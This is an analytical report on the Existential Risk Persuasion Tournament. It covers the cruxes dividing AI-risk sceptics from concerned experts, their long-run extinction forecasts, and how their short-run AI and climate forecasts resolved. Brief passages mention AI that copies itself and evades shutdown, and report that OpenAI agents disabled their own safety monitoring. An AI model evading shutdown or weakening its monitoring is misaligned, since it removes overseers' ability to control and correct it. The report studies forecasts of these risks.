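The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that, by the end of 2030, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding would raise the sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For these numbers to be consistent, the absence of such a finding must lower the estimate to (0.1% − 1% × 1%)/0.99, or 0.091%. The sceptic has a 1% chance of moving up by 0.9 points and a 99% chance of moving down by 0.009 points, an average movement of less than 0.02 points. In the formula, D is about 0.0061 with the finding and 0.0000019 without it, so the value of information is about 0.00006.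 That is less than 2% of the 0.0034 this sceptic would get from knowing whether the catastrophe would happen.

Anyone with a very low estimate faces the same limit. A forecaster whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise above 1%, because that chance alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%.

The table lists the other leading cruxes with median forecasts from 2023. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.

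| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
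| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Tournament superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is very likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI intentionally sways a democratic election, without human direction | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% |

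The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technology and AI seizing influence. Several favourite topics of public debate, including faster American economic growth and compulsory testing of AI models, had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group. Growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 mattered more, at least to the concerned group. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean higher risk and eight thought lower. Some of the eight reasoned that people could get such growth only from AI they had learned to control.

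The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together, but it would close only about one percentage point of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR finds the abilities, Blake rises to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they end up further apart. If it doesn't, Blake stays at about 0.2% and Yael falls to 19.4%. Their combined forecast is a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, which makes the expected gap 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, compared with 22.7 today. (The published reduction of 1.2 points seems to come from applying a percentage calculated on a logarithmic scale to the original gap.) Nearly all the expected agreement comes from Yael's forecast falling if METR doesn't find the abilities.

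FRI asked about one crux at a time, because 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. Asking this way could miss a large combined effect. A sceptic at 0.1% who saw three independent pieces of evidence, each multiplying the odds by ten, would end up at about 50%. If all three were signs of the same underlying progress, the second and third would add much less. The study can't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't rule out that events by 2030 will make the two groups' forecasts converge.

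People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. When asked what the risk would be if AI caused two escalating disasters, the concerned group gave a median of 37% with ten minutes to answer and 17% with an hour. Members of the group often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet three lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI.

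The main cruxes were still open in late 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents weakened their own safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026), but this is not an independent finding of the three abilities in the METR question. As a lesser crux, FRI had asked whether AI would solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which Live Science described in "Why would you ruin your career?". According to the groups' 2023 forecasts, this should leave their risk estimates where they were at the end of the project, at 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

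### Expectations for the longer run

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. They also nearly agreed about the next thousand years: the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

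| Period | Concerned: bad outcome | Sceptics: bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Karger concludes that both groups think AI is dangerous and disagree mainly about when. That is true in percentage points, as the gap is 27 points before 2100 and 10 points over the whole period. But widening the set of outcomes reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts more than lengthening the period does. The groups differed by a factor of 167 on existential catastrophe by 2100, 4.6 on the wider set by the same date, and 1.3 on the wider set over a thousand years. Many sceptics evidently thought AI could do great harm this century but would not cause an existential catastrophe.

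The sceptics most doubted that AI would pursue goals that led it to kill everyone. The concerned group put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 at 12%, which is 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the concerned group's estimate was 0.5%, about 17 times the sceptics' 0.03%.

The sceptics also expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that dominates the world. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use the AI they had built. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

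### Differences in worldview

Many of these forecasts reflected different assumptions about where the burden of proof lies. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about unprecedented events. The concerned group considered what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new.

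One concerned participant noticed that the two sides also calculated the risk in opposite ways. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each with a 25% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The concerned group listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are three, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. These invented inputs all look moderate, but they give risks close to the two groups' starting medians.

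Each group's best crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would lower its own to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply deferring to people they trusted. They think participants assumed those people would change their minds only for good reasons, and did not assume the same of the other side.

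Karger admits that worldview is much harder to measure than the other explanations. FRI's evidence is mostly its own reading of the discussions, and "worldview" could easily become a label for whatever the other three explanations don't account for. He has suggested that a better test would be to ask both groups how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If the people who worry about AI also think that was a narrow escape, they probably disagree with the sceptics about how fragile the world is, and more discussion of AI alone would not settle that disagreement.

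## How the short-run forecasts turned out

### Experts or superforecasters

Anyone who needs a figure for the risk from AI still has to decide how much weight to give each group, and Rodriguez asked Karger about this. She had expected to side with the superforecasters, but their estimates were lower than her own and she began leaning towards the experts, which made her suspicious of her motives.

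Karger gave reasons for trusting each group. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy on geopolitical questions, though only over a year or two. But if AI is changing the world so quickly that only people at the frontier can follow it, a record from ordinary times may be a poor guide, and the experts deserve more weight. Which group to trust therefore depends partly on how different the coming decades will be from the past, which the two groups also disagree about.

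Splitting the difference assumes that the truth lies between the two figures, and Karger warned that nobody knows whether it does. Both groups' figures could be too high, because there is hardly any evidence on whether people can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. Such events almost never happen, so a forecaster who said 1% usually looks as good as one who said one in a million. Both figures could also be too low, since the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join. Karger doubts that this mattered much, because the experts' figures resemble those in earlier surveys. By contrast, three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

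Karger advised decision-makers to try both groups' numbers and see whether their decision changes. If it doesn't, they don't need to choose between the two groups. If it does, they should be less confident in whatever conclusion they reach.

### Two answers on the value of science

Rodriguez's example was a study by Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy. Clancy asked whether faster science does more good than harm, given that it may help people engineer deadly viruses. He used the tournament's forecasts on engineered pathogens, not AI, and converted them into annual risks for a future period in which such attacks are possible.

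If extinction is left out, the benefits of science outweigh the harm whichever group's forecasts are used. The experts' estimate of added deaths was 18 times the superforecasters', but both were far below the level at which the harm would cancel out the benefits, roughly 0.15% of the population a year.

Accounting for extinction risk changes the answer. Clancy derived an annual extinction risk of about 0.023% from the experts' forecasts and 0.00016% from the superforecasters', a 143-fold difference. Using the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of humanity's present wellbeing. That threshold rises to 20,000 to 100,000 years using the superforecasters' figure. Someone who values the long-run future at 1,000 years should therefore want to speed up science if the superforecasters are right, but not if the experts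 are.

Clancy gives the superforecasters about a 75% chance of being right and the experts about 25%. He then assumes a 50% chance that the danger still depends on new discoveries, and a 50% chance that faster science would not also bring defences sooner. Multiplying the experts' 25% by these two figures gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He concedes that a large enough loss in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others.

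### Clancy's reasons for preferring superforecasters

Part of Clancy's case is that the Forecasting Research Institute found lower risk estimates among participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the top fifth at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy thinks the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best.

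Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, and forecasts of extinction cluster near zero, with a few very high ones. Suppose the typical forecast is 1%. Someone who forecasts 0.1% and expects everyone to agree is off by 0.9 percentage points, while someone who forecasts 30% and makes the same assumption is off by 29. If errors are measured in percentage points, the more worried forecaster scores far worse, even though neither understands the other side any better.

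Clancy also suspects that the experts are pessimists by temperament. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has no obvious bearing on asteroids, so general pessimism or optimism probably influenced participants' answers about both. Clancy can easily see why pessimists would become experts on catastrophe, but he finds it hard to see why optimists would become superforecasters, since their forecasts would keep turning out wrong. However, experts and superforecasters agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, which counts against the idea that temperament explains their disagreement.

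There is little direct evidence on the experts' accuracy. In a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up their estimates and got 1.23 attacks at the low end of their ranges, 2.75 at the midpoints and 5.4 at the high end. Apparently there was one attack. Clancy treats this as a small point against the experts. It is very weak evidence, because if attacks occur independently and 2.75 is the correct average, there is still a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

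Other forecasters' records support the opposite conclusion. A reader of FRI's announcement noted that the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out a few forecasters for strong results, including the Samotsvety group and the forecasting site Metaculus. According to the reader, these forecasters rated AI risk higher than the average superforecaster did. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that the forecasters belong to overlapping communities. Neither set of records includes forecasts of events comparable to extinction.

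### What Karger expected in 2024

When the interview came out in September 2024, the tournament's first questions were a few months from their deadline. Karger expected "muddled" results, with superforecasters ahead on some questions and experts ahead on others, perhaps including those about AI. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of events would show who was right about the long run.

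On one AI question, the experts' forecast already seemed more accurate. FRI asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI training run by the end of 2024. The superforecasters said $35 million and the experts about $65 million. Some superforecasters reasoned that cheaper computing and a shortage of training data would hold spending down. Karger thought both figures would prove too low, and the superforecasters' would be further off. FRI's summary of the resolved questions does not give the outcome.

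### The AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its accuracy study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, in September 2025. By then it knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, apparently counting each deadline as a separate question. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to the actual results of four AI tests.

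| Test | Task | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance in the leading contest for school pupils | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

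AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress on all four tests, but the experts came closer, giving the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would put the experts' advantage at about 65 to 1. Someone who began with even odds on which group better understood AI progress would then be 98% sure that it was the experts. But the results clearly were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on several of these tests at once.

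Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI advances quickly, in which case all four results happen, and that otherwise none of them does. She gives 10% to each result and also to all four together, rather than the 1 in 10,000 she would get by multiplying. An expert who puts the chance of rapid progress at 25% gives 25% to the whole set. The evidence then favours the expert by only 2.5 to 1, and someone who began with even odds ends up 71% confident in the expert. The real figure is between these extremes, probably nearer the lower one, because a forecaster who knew about the jump on MATH would have expected good results on the Olympiad too.

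*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a separate experiment with a similar result, in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks, including MATH, from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This makes it less likely that the tournament's result was due to who happened to sign up, although both included MATH.

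### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off, which helps to explain why their lead on AI disappeared. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

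The experts had therefore expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, and they did better where technology moved quickly and worse where it moved slowly. The two fields have different specialists, so this may not reflect a shared tendency. But it weakens the argument that the AI results prove special insight, because anyone who expects rapid progress in their own field would have produced the same pattern.

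In FRI's other comparisons, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. Yet individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both kinds favor forecasters who expect current conditions or trends to continue.

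Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. The no-change algorithm would have done very badly on the AI questions, since it predicts that benchmark scores never rise. Its good overall result reflects the mix of questions more than it supports assuming slow change in AI.

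### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to believe. It compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero and statistically insignificant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

This result is compatible with the AI experts being both more worried about AI and less surprised by its progress, because the accuracy scores cover every subject. A good forecast about MMLU could be offset by a bad one about hydrogen. A score for AI alone would be more relevant, but it would rest on four closely linked results, so it would mainly reflect how fast each person had expected AI to improve.

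Karger had also foreseen that short-run scores might not separate people who disagreed about 2100, since people who give the same answers get the same score. When FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, it found that their short-run forecasts were very similar. Karger told Rodriguez that even among the experts, those who expected higher spending on training runs did not seem to hold very different views about risk.

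Scores on only 38 questions also depend partly on luck, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people. So the near-zero correlation is strong evidence against a close link between forecasting skill and either view of the risk, but a modest link in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

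### Developments by late 2026

Leading AI models have continued to improve and now score above 90% on MMLU, which leaves the test little room to measure further progress. This improvement strengthens the experts' case about the speed of AI progress. It is less directly relevant to the disagreement about extinction, much of which is about what people and AI systems will do once the capabilities exist.

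FRI now tracks such expectations through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Unlike a single tournament, repeated surveys can show when each group changes its mind. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses the panel's fifth wave, published in February 2026. In that wave, FRI asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing human and AI forecasts. The median superforecaster said 2028, and superforecasters were the most optimistic group about automated forecasting.

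On short-run questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between Metaculus's professionals and the best bots. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone. Even if AI systems clearly beat superforecasters, that would not settle whom to trust about 2100, because AI systems have no long-run record either.

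### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Those about AI include the date of the first publicly known "advanced AI", American spending on computer research and development, labor force participation across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, and the share of American GDP from software and information services. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* also gives a 2030 deadline for the question about the largest training run. The economic questions matter because the groups disagreed much more about AI's effects on the economy than about its abilities.

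Other questions cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture and the share of electricity from solar and wind. FRI will also check whether nuclear weapons have caused significant casualties and count the international public health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two such emergencies. FRI can then test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction, and whether they are the same people who had forecast well by 2025.

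One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does affirm it, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about which group to trust.
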